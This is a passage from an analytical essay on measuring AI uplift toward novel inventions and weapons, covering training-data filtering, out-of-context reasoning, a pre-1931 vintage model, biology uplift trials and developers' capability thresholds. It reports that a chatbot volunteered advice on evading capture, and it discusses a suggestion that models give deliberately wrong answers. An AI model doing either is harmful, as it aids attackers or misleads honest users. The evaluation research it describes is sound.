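In other words, the token-filtered model was about as good at medical text as an ordinary model with 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the study had 61 million, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending a trend line beyond the data. Token filtering's advantage over document filtering is large enough that the exact figure hardly matters.

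The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology and no worse in other subjects. When asked ordinary health questions, they used medical words, but rarely correctly. For example, one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

Token filtering was also harder to undo than a leading method for making a finished model unlearn a subject. For the largest models, restoring the lost medical ability took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens after the stricter version of filtering as after unlearning.

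Filtering depends on an accurate classifier. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate for a poor classifier by removing far more text, but that also made the models worse at everything else.

A developer could withhold one passage of a patent from training and keep the rest. But the rest might contain clues to what is missing, such as the problem the hidden part solves or how it connects to the other parts.

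### What proxy scores and small models leave unproved

Proxy scores measure only one part of the ability that people worry about, because choosing the right answer from a list is very different from designing something. A model might know which materials hold a charge in the dark and still be unable to propose a copier. It might also fail that question but design a good copier after reading a page about materials.

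The scores can also rise for reasons other than knowledge of the withheld material. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite the withheld papers with false information and trained some of the filtered models on the result. They expected the falsehoods to make the models more resistant to fine-tuning, but proxy scores often went up. They suspect that biology-like text made the models better at guessing.

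These experiments also don't show which of the removed documents mattered. O'Brien and colleagues removed a broad mixture of text, much of it harmless, and their results apply to the mixture as a whole. None of the three studies removed patents as a separate group. The expert-labelled examples behind O'Brien and colleagues' filter were scientific papers. To help the filter recognise other kinds of writing, the team had a model rewrite some of the papers as lectures, exams and articles, but not as patents. Such a filter might therefore miss patents more often than papers because of their legal wording.

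Model size is the biggest uncertainty. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few texts that slip through or from a few examples in a prompt. Larger corpora also give a filter more chances to fail. Qwen3 8B trained on about 65 times as many tokens as the *Deep Ignorance* models. If both corpora had the same share of relevant text and the filter missed the same fraction of it, about 65 times as much would get through.

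Filtering probably works best on precise facts that appear in few places. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this to explain why filtering removed specialised biology knowledge in their experiment, while other researchers have had mixed results making models safer by filtering out toxic language. A model can produce toxic language without precise knowledge. By the same reasoning, filtering would offer little protection against a design that follows from textbook principles.

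### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

Filters look for documents that state or discuss a fact. But *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) showed that a model can sometimes work out a fact that no training document states. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the clues are in the training data and not in the prompt.

The best-known experiment in "Connecting the Dots" fine-tuned a model on the distances between various real cities and a city identified only by a made-up label. For example, the distances might be 340 kilometres to London, 880 to Berlin and 1,050 to Madrid. The first distance narrows the location to a circle, the second to two points, and the third to Paris. No single distance identifies the city, and a filter that removed every mention of Paris would leave all three in the training data.

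After this training, the researchers asked the model about the city without repeating the distances. The model could identify the city as Paris and use that fact to answer further questions, without first writing out any reasoning.

In other experiments, models could report whether a coin was biased when the training data contained only the results of individual flips. GPT-3.5 also learned simple rules from pairs of inputs and outputs. For the rule 3x + 2, the pairs would include 1 and 5, 2 and 8, and 5 and 17. The model could then write the rule as code and work backwards from an output of 17 to an input of 5.

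These inferences were unreliable, especially for smaller models and more complicated patterns. The fine-tuning data also made inference easier than it would normally be, because it consisted entirely of clues to one kind of hidden fact. In a real corpus, a few relevant sentences might be spread over trillions of tokens.

A more important limit is that the model had already learned a great deal about Paris in its original training and only had to connect the label to the city. The experiment therefore closely resembles a document with a name blacked out. If the corpus describes the missing component elsewhere, a model may be able to fill in the blank. The experiment provides much weaker evidence about whether a model could reconstruct a component that nothing in its corpus describes.

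Experiments on other tasks have found similar effects. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts a 2023 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on descriptions of Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it answered in German, so it had turned a description into behaviour. In another experiment, models that had learned to make risky choices could describe themselves as risky, although their training text never included that description.

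Models may also learn which sources are reliable. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes experiments in which models learned more from sources that fitted the rest of the training data than from sources that contradicted it. If the same thing happens in pretraining, a patent with invented results might influence a model less when other documents contradict it, but few documents contradict an obscure patent.

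GPT-3.5 is several generations old. Smaller models did worse at these tasks, so current models may well do better. The experiment is worth repeating on them before anyone relies on blacking out names.

### A model that stops at 1930

Another way to withhold an invention is to train a model only on text from before the invention existed. This avoids having to find every document about it, as long as the texts are dated correctly. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe the largest such model they knew of in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, court decisions and patents. They chose this cutoff because American works from before 1931 are out of copyright.

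They also trained a "modern twin" on recent web text. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the models' public download page, the two have the same architecture and used the same amount of computation.

Levine and colleagues propose testing whether a model like talkie can come up with inventions and discoveries made after its cutoff. Their examples are Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines and Carlson's xerography patent. They also cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity as Einstein did in 1915.

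They propose this test but don't report results from it. In a more modest experiment, they measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to talkie. Descriptions of events after 1930 were more surprising, particularly those from the 1950s and 1960s. Surprise stopped rising after that.

A second experiment comes closer to invention. Levine and colleagues gave vintage models of various sizes some example programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked them to write new ones. Performance improved slowly with size but remained far behind that of models trained on the web. Every correct answer was a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, talkie was given a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The change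 evidently reflects an understanding that decoding reverses encoding, but most of the program was already in the prompt.

Talkie and its modern twin were trained on entirely different text, so comparing them is a weaker causal test than comparing the paired models in *Deep Ignorance*, which were trained on largely the same text. Talkie did worse than its twin on tests of knowledge, and leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 only halved the gap. The two were much closer on language and arithmetic.

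Scanning errors probably explain some of the remaining gap. When Levine and colleagues trained models on old texts transcribed by ordinary scanning software, the models learned only 30% as efficiently as they did from human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%. If talkie failed to invent something, it might be because its training text was garbled rather than because its ability was limited.

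### How later knowledge gets in

A dated test is invalid if the training data describes the invention, and talkie's corpus included some text from after its cutoff date. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name some of his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War, the founding of the United Nations and the division of Germany.

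Levine and colleagues think modern information probably got into the training data through misdated modern documents and through later introductions or footnotes in old books. They built a classifier to catch documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. Better scanning software can make the problem worse, because systems based on modern language models sometimes insert modern facts into the text they transcribe.

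Patents have this problem too, because a database might label a document with the date the inventor first applied, even if the text is from a much later continuation. The page showing an old patent may also list newer patents that cite it, and their titles could reveal later inventions.

The chatbot version of talkie had another source of modern influence. To teach it to follow instructions, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this inevitably shaped its behaviour, and the smaller version answered in numbered lists after this training. Anyone testing for invention should use the base model, which didn't go through this stage.

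*SciTBERT* describes a less obvious leak through the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, which also learns from a corpus. If that corpus includes text from after the model's cutoff date, a word that became common only later may get its own token, which gives the model information about the future before training starts. The researchers therefore built a new tokenizer for each yearly cutoff from 2013 to 2025.

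The patents used to train the SciTBERT models are dated by year of application. US applications usually stay confidential for about 18 months, so the 2015 model could have trained on inventions that outsiders couldn't read about until 2017. The application date is reasonable for studying what inventors were working on at the time, but a test against prior art would need the publication date. The models also only convert documents into lists of numbers for comparison, so they can't propose an invention.

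### What a xerography test would take

Talkie's corpus may well contain Lichtenberg's powder patterns and Smith's discovery about selenium, the two old findings behind Carlson's process. It shouldn't contain Selényi's work from the 1930s, which Carlson had read about, so the model would have to work out more on its own than Carlson did.

Testers would first have to check whether any withheld material had leaked into the training data. They could ask the base model about later copiers, and test whether it predicts passages from Carlson's patent better than passages from similar patents of the same years. A general test of historical knowledge could miss a leak, because the training data might contain one misdated patent and nothing else from the 1940s.

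The wording of the question would matter almost as much. A prompt that mentions light and static electricity reveals most of the idea. Asking for a faster way to copy documents reveals almost none of it, but that question has many other sensible answers, such as better carbon paper. Testers could start with the vague question, add one hint at a time and record how many hints the model needs. The modern twin would be a useful control. If it doesn't suggest xerography either, even though its training text probably describes it, the question is too vague.

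Researchers should also set the number of attempts and the marking scheme in advance. A marker who already knows how a copier works could probably find one answer among ten thousand that comes close by luck. The list of elements used to compare Carlson's copier with prior art would make a good marking scheme, because the model would have to connect the parts correctly to match it.

Suppose the model then described the whole process in response to a vague question. If it also mentioned Carlson's handkerchief, the most likely explanation would be a leak. If the model had passed the leak checks and described a working process that used different materials, that would be strong evidence that it had worked it out from older principles.

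A failure would be much harder to interpret. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Current models train on tens of trillions of tokens, and there may not be enough old English text to build a vintage model that matches them. So if a model like talkie couldn't invent the copier, that wouldn't show that a current model couldn't make a comparable step from what it knows today.

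## Comparing the model with a person who can read and search

Even if a model can work out an idea that was missing from its training data, it gives a person uplift only if that person couldn't have got as far by reading. Long before language models existed, a few people worked out secret weapon designs largely from public sources.

### What people have done with open sources

In the spring of 1964, Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, began a secret project called the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a small country could design a nuclear weapon without classified information. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the laboratory gave the job to two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn later left. None of the three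 had worked on weapons.

The physicists could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers, but they had to avoid classified material. Their supervising committee communicated with them only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression.

Dobson and Selden completed their final draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. They had chosen the harder of two basic types of bomb, partly because it was the more interesting problem. James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the official report, later told them their bomb would have exploded with roughly the force of the one dropped on Hiroshima.

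Frank doubted that any three physicists could have done it. These three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates, and the laboratory had picked them for their ability to do independent research. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists had not. They only had to produce a design. The report put the typical cost of the plants needed to make the nuclear material at $60 million in 1960s money, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff.

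Howard Morland had much less training. He was a freelance journalist with an economics degree and five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. In 1978 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, commissioned him to write about the secrecy around nuclear weapons. He spent six months reading, visiting weapons plants and interviewing government employees, and pieced together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had for years challenged his graduate students to produce a workable hydrogen bomb design, and none had succeeded. When he saw Morland's draft, he sent it to the Department of Energy.

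In March 1979 the government asked a federal court to stop publication, arguing that the article contained secret data under the Atomic Energy Act, even though Morland had written it himself and had never held a security clearance. The magazine's lawyers replied that the information was public, and a physicist at a government laboratory swore that any competent colleague could derive it from an encyclopaedia article. Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication.

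The magazine appealed. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who had compiled his own account of the bomb as a hobby. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. The appeals court never ruled on whether the government can suppress what a private citizen assembles from public facts.

Morland's work is weaker evidence than Livermore's of what reading alone can achieve. Some of the people he interviewed may have accidentally revealed classified information, and he published a correction a month after the article came out. He also explained how a weapon works, which is much easier than producing a design that a machine shop could build.

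### How an uplift trial works

Neither case measured how much any particular tool helped, because there was nobody to compare these people with. An uplift trial supplies the comparison. Researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds and randomly assign some of them to a control group, which has only the internet. The others get the internet and one or more language models. Everyone has the same task and the same amount of time, and ideally the people who score the work don't know which group it came from. The simplest measure is a ratio:

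uplift = success rate with a model ÷ success rate with the internet alone

Suppose researchers ask 100 people to build a working dry copier. If 10 of the 50 people in the control group succeed and 15 of the 50 people with a model do, the ratio of success rates is 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean the model made no difference.

The result depends a great deal on who takes part. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift may vary with what users already know, and that experts may use models to bridge gaps between their own field and a neighbouring one. A trial with complete beginners might therefore find no uplift from a model that would greatly help a good chemist who needs some biology.

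A control group that doesn't use a language model has become harder to arrange, because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. If the control group reads those answers, the trial compares two groups that both have help from a model.

Researchers must also choose a task and how to score it. Written plans are safe and cheap to collect, but a convincing plan may fail in practice. Laboratory work is a better test, and participants can do it with harmless materials. Scoring each attempt as a success or failure is clear, but it discards a lot of information when almost everyone fails.

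Finally, the trial needs enough people. Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if that effect is real. To plan a trial, researchers guess the success rates in the two groups, p₁ and p₂, and calculate how many people they need. If they are testing only whether the model helps, at the usual 5% significance level and with 90% power, the number in each group is roughly:

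n ≈ 8.6 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Because the difference between the rates is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people.

The first well-known trials appeared in 2024 and involved no laboratory work. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study for the research institute RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had small teams plan fictional attacks over several weeks. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Experts scored how workable the plans were, and the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. But with about a dozen teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect.

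In *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation*, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI gave research tasks to 50 biology experts and 50 students, half of whom could use GPT-4. The model raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither increase was statistically significant. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are so old.

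### A trial in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public hands-on trial of this kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of experience with the main techniques.

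The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together they resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used unrelated, low-risk materials for each task so that participants couldn't combine their results into anything dangerous. The main measure was how many people completed the middle three tasks.

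The control group had 76 people, and firewalls blocked their access to AI tools, including the summaries in search results. The other 77 could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before random assignment, then worked without guidance. Nobody explained the equipment, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Two couriers collected the finished samples and mixed the groups' work together before anyone assessed it.

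Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 in the control group (6.6%).

The models looked more useful in the individual tasks, where people who had them did better on four of the five, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues also broke the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them the completion rate was higher among people with models.

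### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

The main result had a p-value of 0.759, meaning that if models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76% of the time. It does not mean there is a 76% probability that models make no difference. There were so few successes that two more in the model group would have put that group ahead.

The trial turned out to be much too small for the question. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the sequence. The formula gives:

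n ≈ 8.6 × (0.153 + 0.241) ÷ 0.216² ≈ 73 people per group

Their own calculation gave about 75, which is roughly what they recruited. But far fewer people succeeded than they had expected. Suppose models really do double the odds of success, which would raise a success rate of 6.6% to about 12.3%. To have a 90% chance of detecting this, the trial would have needed:

n ≈ 8.6 × (0.061 + 0.108) ÷ 0.0576² ≈ 440 people per group

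Hong and colleagues estimate that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The researchers also combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that a person with a language model is about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 out of 100 people can do a task with the internet alone, about 28 could do it with a language model, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 52. They put the probability that language models help at 85.5%. This analysis deserves less weight than the main test because the researchers added it after low completion rates had left the planned tests with little statistical power.

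So the trial is compatible with a slightly harmful effect, no effect or a doubling. It counts against a very large effect, at least for these users and these models. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Much more capable models have come out since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for the most capable models.

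The trial could also overstate the danger. Its participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy materials or combine the tasks into one continuous project. (The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, which the researchers consulted on the design but which had no authority over it.)

There is little other hands-on evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees with no laboratory experience attempted a procedure using either an AI model or only the internet. Hong and colleagues note that the few studies of this kind before theirs were very small or very short.

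### Why written tests give more dramatic results

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. Participants with language models did better on seven of the eight sets than those with only the internet. After statistical adjustment, overall accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with language models.

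Accuracy rose about three and a half times. The paper's summary says "4.16 times more accurate", but that figure is an odds ratio. Its 95% interval is 2.63 to 6.87, so the effect is large even at the low end. A bigger reservation is that only ten people, all from non-scientific backgrounds, did the written and multiple-choice problems. Another 47, who could program, did the coding problems.

Novices with models outscored experts without them on the *Virology Capabilities Test*, the set of practical laboratory questions on which o3 had scored twice as high as specialists. The novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while the experts scored 22.2%. On a similar test of molecular biology, the experts scored higher than novices with models, 32.5% against 25.3%. The comparison may be unfair to the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time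 and up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

Zhang's and Hong's studies could easily both be right, because their tasks are so different.

Experts write the questions in an expert benchmark, so the questions use the correct technical terms and usually include the details that matter. A beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out what is relevant and describe it to the model. Hong and colleagues think this difference may explain part of the gap between benchmark scores and their results. Experts can also spot a bad answer and ask a better follow-up question, which beginners often can't.

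Laboratory work also requires getting many steps right in a row. If a procedure has ten independent steps and a person has an 80% chance of getting each one right, the chance of finishing without an error is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 90% per step, it is about 35%. So a user's experiment can fail even when the model is very good at answering questions about each step.

People don't always use models as well as they could. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often did better than novices who were using models. On the molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices with models, though novices with models did better on one set of difficult academic questions. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image for analysis, though a photograph might be the easiest way to show a model what cells look like.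 But people who used the models more didn't do noticeably better at growing cells, so it isn't clear that heavier use would help.

### The argument that it is all public

In April 2026 the New York Times reported on more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots had given scientists information about biological weapons. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of that report, includes the companies' replies. Google said that its biologists had reviewed the scientists' conversations with an earlier version of Gemini and found the information publicly available and not harmful. OpenAI made a similar point about an Indian doctor whom police had accused of trying to extract a toxin with advice from ChatGPT. Its spokesperson said that, judging by public reports, he had looked for information already accessible online.

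All three companies, including Anthropic, also said that the conversations didn't provide enough detail for someone to cause harm. This is a separate defence, because the amount of detail in an answer doesn't determine whether its content is new or already public.

Sceptics turn the first defence into a general argument that models add nothing. It has three premises:

1. Everything the model says is already in public sources.
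2. A person who wanted that information could find those sources.
3. Having found them, the person could tell which were reliable, understand them and put them together.

The first premise is often true. By definition, it is true when the model's output is a verbatim copy or faithful paraphrase of a public document, and it is true of the parts of a recombination. It is false for a genuine invention, and the scientists in the report think they may have seen one. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that Claude had given him a recipe for a new toxin based on an existing drug. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic replied that producing "plausible-sounding text" is very different from giving someone what they would need to act. Nobody can say whether the recipe would work without testing it.

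But the argument depends mostly on the other two premises, which people tend to leave unstated. The history of nuclear secrecy gives good reason to doubt them. When the Department of Energy reviewed the Nth Country report for release, it removed the physicists' entire bibliography, although every item on it came from the open literature. Its officials evidently thought a list of the right public documents was worth keeping secret.

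The *Progressive* case raised the same problem. A group of scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained to a senator that the government, in its sworn statements, had in effect confirmed that Morland's account was largely correct, which they said nobody could have deduced from unclassified sources. Even if all of Morland's information was public, readers still gained something by learning that it was right.

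### What a model can add to public documents

The time a model saves is the easiest benefit to measure. Participants with models saved six days on growing cells in an eight-week trial, a useful but modest gain. They also submitted their first requests for materials sooner when joining pieces of DNA, but they asked for the correct materials about as often as the control group did, so some of that speed was wasted.

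Saving time could matter more for a project like Livermore's, which took years. It could also keep someone from giving up at the start. In Hong and colleagues' study, more participants began the tasks when they had a model. Still, a determined person with a good library can tolerate a slow search.

Choosing the right source may matter more. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper for one of their eight sets of problems, a virology design challenge. This was the only set on which models didn't help. People scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed the step where a model would have been most useful. If so, much of the uplift on other tasks may come from finding the right document. This is only a guess, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused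 to answer.

In the copier example, a reader might find one document that recommends a selenium plate and another that rejects it, and conclude that the literature contradicts itself. A model that explained the difference between metallic and amorphous selenium would add something to what the reader found, even though both documents are public.

Translation is a weaker case, because although a model could help someone who can't read Hungarian understand an account of Selényi's experiments, so could ordinary translation software. A model is more likely to have an advantage in pointing out foreign work that the user doesn't know about or wouldn't think to search for, whether the model learned of it in training or finds it by searching. Neither Hong's nor Zhang's trial measured this.

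A public document also can't correct a reader's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues estimate that access to models increased the share of responses with a corrected major error by 37 percentage points, though the 95% interval was very wide, from 6 to 67 points. Only 12% of participants named error detection as the most useful kind of help, but Zhang and colleagues think it may account for more of the improvement than the explanations participants said they valued.

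Hong and colleagues' control group may have had less access to help with failed experiments than an ordinary internet user. Participants could read discussion forums but not post questions, since that would have let them get help from experts. In real life, people ask strangers to diagnose their failed experiments. Someone working on a weapon might not ask for fear of attracting attention, which would make a model's private help more valuable to them.

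A model's contribution is hardest to test when it gives information the user didn't ask for. A search engine is little help in finding such information, because the user doesn't know to search for it. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test its chatbot, told the Times that it was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". Its answers included practical matters such as how an attacker might avoid being caught.

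Other specialists who read the transcripts partly supported this concern. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan, because experienced people often have more trouble turning a pathogen into a weapon than producing it. Outsiders can't examine the conversations, so these opinions are better evidence of what worries specialists than of how much a model helps. The laboratory trial and the written tests can't settle the matter either, because the researchers told participants what to do. A person who had to devise the whole plan might benefit more from unrequested suggestions, or might follow more bad ones.

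### Errors and practical work

A model can also leave its user worse off than a search would. In Hong and colleagues' trial, models frequently gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes that a beginner may be unable to recognise. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while the control group became more convinced that models would have helped.

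False confidence makes errors worse, and both groups in Zhang and colleagues' study were overconfident, the control group more so. When participants said they were 100% confident in an answer, those with models scored about 45% on average, while the control group scored about 35%. Using models made people both more confident and more accurate, so this evidence doesn't support the idea that models mainly create an illusion of knowledge.

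Zhang and colleagues go further and suggest that a plausible but wrong answer may deter a malicious user better than a refusal. A user can easily recognise a refusal and look elsewhere, whereas a wrong answer may lead them to waste time on something that doesn't work. But deliberately giving false answers would also mislead honest researchers who asked similar questions.

The best argument for a small effect is that weapons require practical work. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared viruses to Swiss watches and doubted that an amateur could take one apart and put it back together. Hong and colleagues' results partly support his view. Few people in either group completed the core sequence, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows manual technique better than text does.

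This argument doesn't depend on the information being public, so sceptics can be right about the practical obstacles even if a model adds to what a person can learn by reading. The argument is less reassuring about people who already have the skills, and Palacios himself said he was concerned about experienced people using AI.

We can't tell from newspaper reports how much practical difficulty remains. Herald Business gives a second-hand account of a Wall Street Journal investigation in which experts reviewed ChatGPT conversations and judged some responses accurate and simple enough for someone with only high-school biology. This conflicts with the companies' claim that such conversations lack the necessary detail. But the experts were judging text, and participants in Hong and colleagues' study often failed even with a staffed laboratory, harmless materials and unlimited attempts.

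### A model with search and a model without it

Whether a model can search matters when assessing uplift, but this distinction is often missing from arguments about it.

| | Person with a search engine | Model without search | Model with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available information | Whatever the person finds online | What the weights retain and what is in the prompt | Both |
| Text published after the knowledge cutoff | Yes | Only if the user pastes it in | Yes |
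| Checking the source | The person has the page | The user must look for a source | The user can follow the links |
| Effect of removing a document from the corpus | None | May remove details found in few places | Small, if the page is still online |

A model can be very useful even without search. Zhang and colleagues tested models alone on the multiple-choice tests by giving them the questions, apparently with no search tool. The models still did better than many novices who had both models and the internet, so much of what the tests required must have been in the weights or reachable by reasoning. A person can also run an openly released model without search on their own computer, where no company will see the questions.

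Search should help most with recent work and with obscure details that training doesn't preserve. It also gives the user a page to check the answer against. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes more generally that software that lets a model plan and use tools can make it more capable.

Web search doesn't remove a model's errors. A scientist who spoke to the Times anonymously asked Google's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes long reports, for a procedure for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic. The scientist judged its 8,000-word response not entirely accurate, but still potentially a significant help to someone with bad intentions.

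Neither trial separated the effect of the model's own knowledge from that of its search tool. Everyone in Hong and colleagues' model group also had internet access. Zhang and colleagues let participants use Deep Research once an hour alongside other models, but didn't compare people who had it with people who didn't.

A better trial would have four groups. The first would have only the internet. The second would also have a model without search, and the third would have the same model with search. The fourth would have a model with search whose developers had removed the relevant documents from its training data. If the third and fourth groups did equally well, removing the documents would have achieved little for a product that can search. This is plausible, because O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one when the prompt contained a summary of the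 missing paper.

Such a trial would be expensive. If success rates were as low as Hong and colleagues found, it would need about 440 people per group, or more than 1,700 altogether, to detect a doubling of the odds. To get an answer from a few hundred people, researchers would probably have to use easier tasks or score each step separately.

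## How developers decide whether a model helps with known or with novel weapons

Developers have to judge a model before releasing it, usually without a trial anywhere near that large. The leading companies define dangerous levels of ability in advance, test new models against them, and add safeguards when a model seems to reach one. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a lower level for help with known weapons and a higher level mainly for help with new weapons.

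### The levels and the users they describe

Anthropic calls its levels for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 defines a CB-1 model as one that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic technical background.

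CB-2 covers novel weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. A well-funded team could then use the model instead of recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

OpenAI's levels are High and Critical. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI defines novices as people with a basic technical background in a relevant field, much like the users in CB-1. Fortune (2025) described them more loosely, as people with "little to no scientific expertise", when OpenAI warned that its next models would probably reach this level. The difference matters because a model that can guide a biology graduate through a procedure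 may be useless to someone with no laboratory experience.

A model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it could make a biological threat with no human help. The second criterion includes known threats, so a model can be Critical without helping to develop a novel weapon.

OpenAI assigns its levels separately for each field. GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) applies that label to Astra's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The label is therefore not evidence that Astra can help anyone invent a weapon.

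Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent is CBRN Uplift 1. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework defines this level as a model helping people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The definition also covers radiological and nuclear weapons, and it doesn't mention novelty or scientific training. It would therefore include help to a poorly funded expert, while CB-1 concerns people with only basic training.

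Small changes in wording can decide whether a model reaches a threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic changed CB-2 from assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" to replacing a world-leading specialist, and called the change a clarification. But helping experts is much easier than replacing one. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-funded expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially improve their chances, which might have been enough to reach CB-2 under the older wording.

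### What the tests measured

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in two forms with the same weights. The public version, Fable 5, has extra filters, and only vetted partners can use Mythos 5 itself. Anthropic treats the model as CB-1, but it hasn't shown that the model could help someone with basic training through the whole process of making a weapon. It found this hard to judge with confidence and applied the CB-1 safeguards anyway, as it had for earlier models.

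The table lists the main tests of Mythos 5 and of its successor, Mythos 5.1, from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer model.

| Test and level | Mythos 5 (June) | Mythos 5.1 (September) | Could recall explain a good result? | Outsiders' part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology planning tasks (CB-1) | 0.77 and 0.91 | 0.81 and 0.87 | Partly | Three organisations helped develop them |
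| *Virology Capabilities Test* (CB-1) | 0.56 | 0.58, on an updated version | Partly | Outsiders supplied it |
| DNA design (CB-1) | 2 of 10 targets | 1 of 10 targets | Partly | Outsiders supplied it |
| RNA prediction and design (CB-2) | Above the 90th percentile of people on prediction | Same | No | Dyno Therapeutics supplied and graded it |
| Virus-shell prediction (CB-2) | Beat a specialised protein model | Same | No | Dyno Therapeutics supplied and scored it |
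| Crop-disease exercise (both) | Two of three generalist teams beat every specialist team | Specialist teams slightly ahead | Partly | Independent experts graded it |
| Expert ratings (both) | Near specialist level in chemistry | Median of 2 out of 4 in biology | Partly | Outside experts took part |

Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable on the planning tasks, and expert virologists average 0.221 on the *Virology Capabilities Test*.

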